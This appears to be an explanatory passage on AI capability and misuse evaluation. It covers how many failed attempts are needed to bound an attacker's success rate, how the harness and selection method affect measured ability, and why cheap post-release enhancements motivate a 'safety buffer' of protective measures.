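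An evaluator needs many attempts to show that a user is unlikely to succeed. A user with 1,000 tries has less than an even chance only if the success rate per try is below about 0.07%. To be 95% confident that the rate is that low, the evaluator would need to see about 4,300 failures in a row. But repeated attempts are more useful for some kinds of misuse than others. Someone attacking a copy of a system can fail in private as often as they like, while a failed attack on the real system may alert its owner.

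Using the extra computation poorly can also hide what a model can do. Evaluators who saw only the judge's results on SELF-POT's programming tasks would have concluded that extra attempts made the models worse, although better selection from the same programs could have raised scores by almost seven points. The harness also affects results, as ARC Prize found with GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3. A careful test therefore varies the budget, the harness and the selection method.

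Testing a model before release can't cover enhancements that people invent afterwards. Training a leading model costs tens of millions of dollars or more, but Davidson and colleagues found that adding an enhancement usually takes less than 1% of the original training compute, and sometimes less than 0.01%. Many more people can therefore improve a model than can train one. Davidson and colleagues suggest a "safety buffer", in which developers introduce protective measures before a model reaches the level of ability they consider dangerous.

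The compute-equivalent gain gives a rough idea of how large the buffer should be. If later enhancements improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would, protection should start with models trained on a fifth to a twentieth of the compute at which an unenhanced model becomes dangerous. That buffer may still be too small, because some gains on single tests were far larger, and Davidson and colleagues could not say how large the combined gain from several enhancements would be.

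In the 80,000 Hours interview, Ord agreed that expensive inference lets researchers study abilities years before they become cheap enough for wide use. With o3's score on the ARC puzzles, researchers had less than two years' warning, and they had it only because someone had paid for the 1,024 samples.
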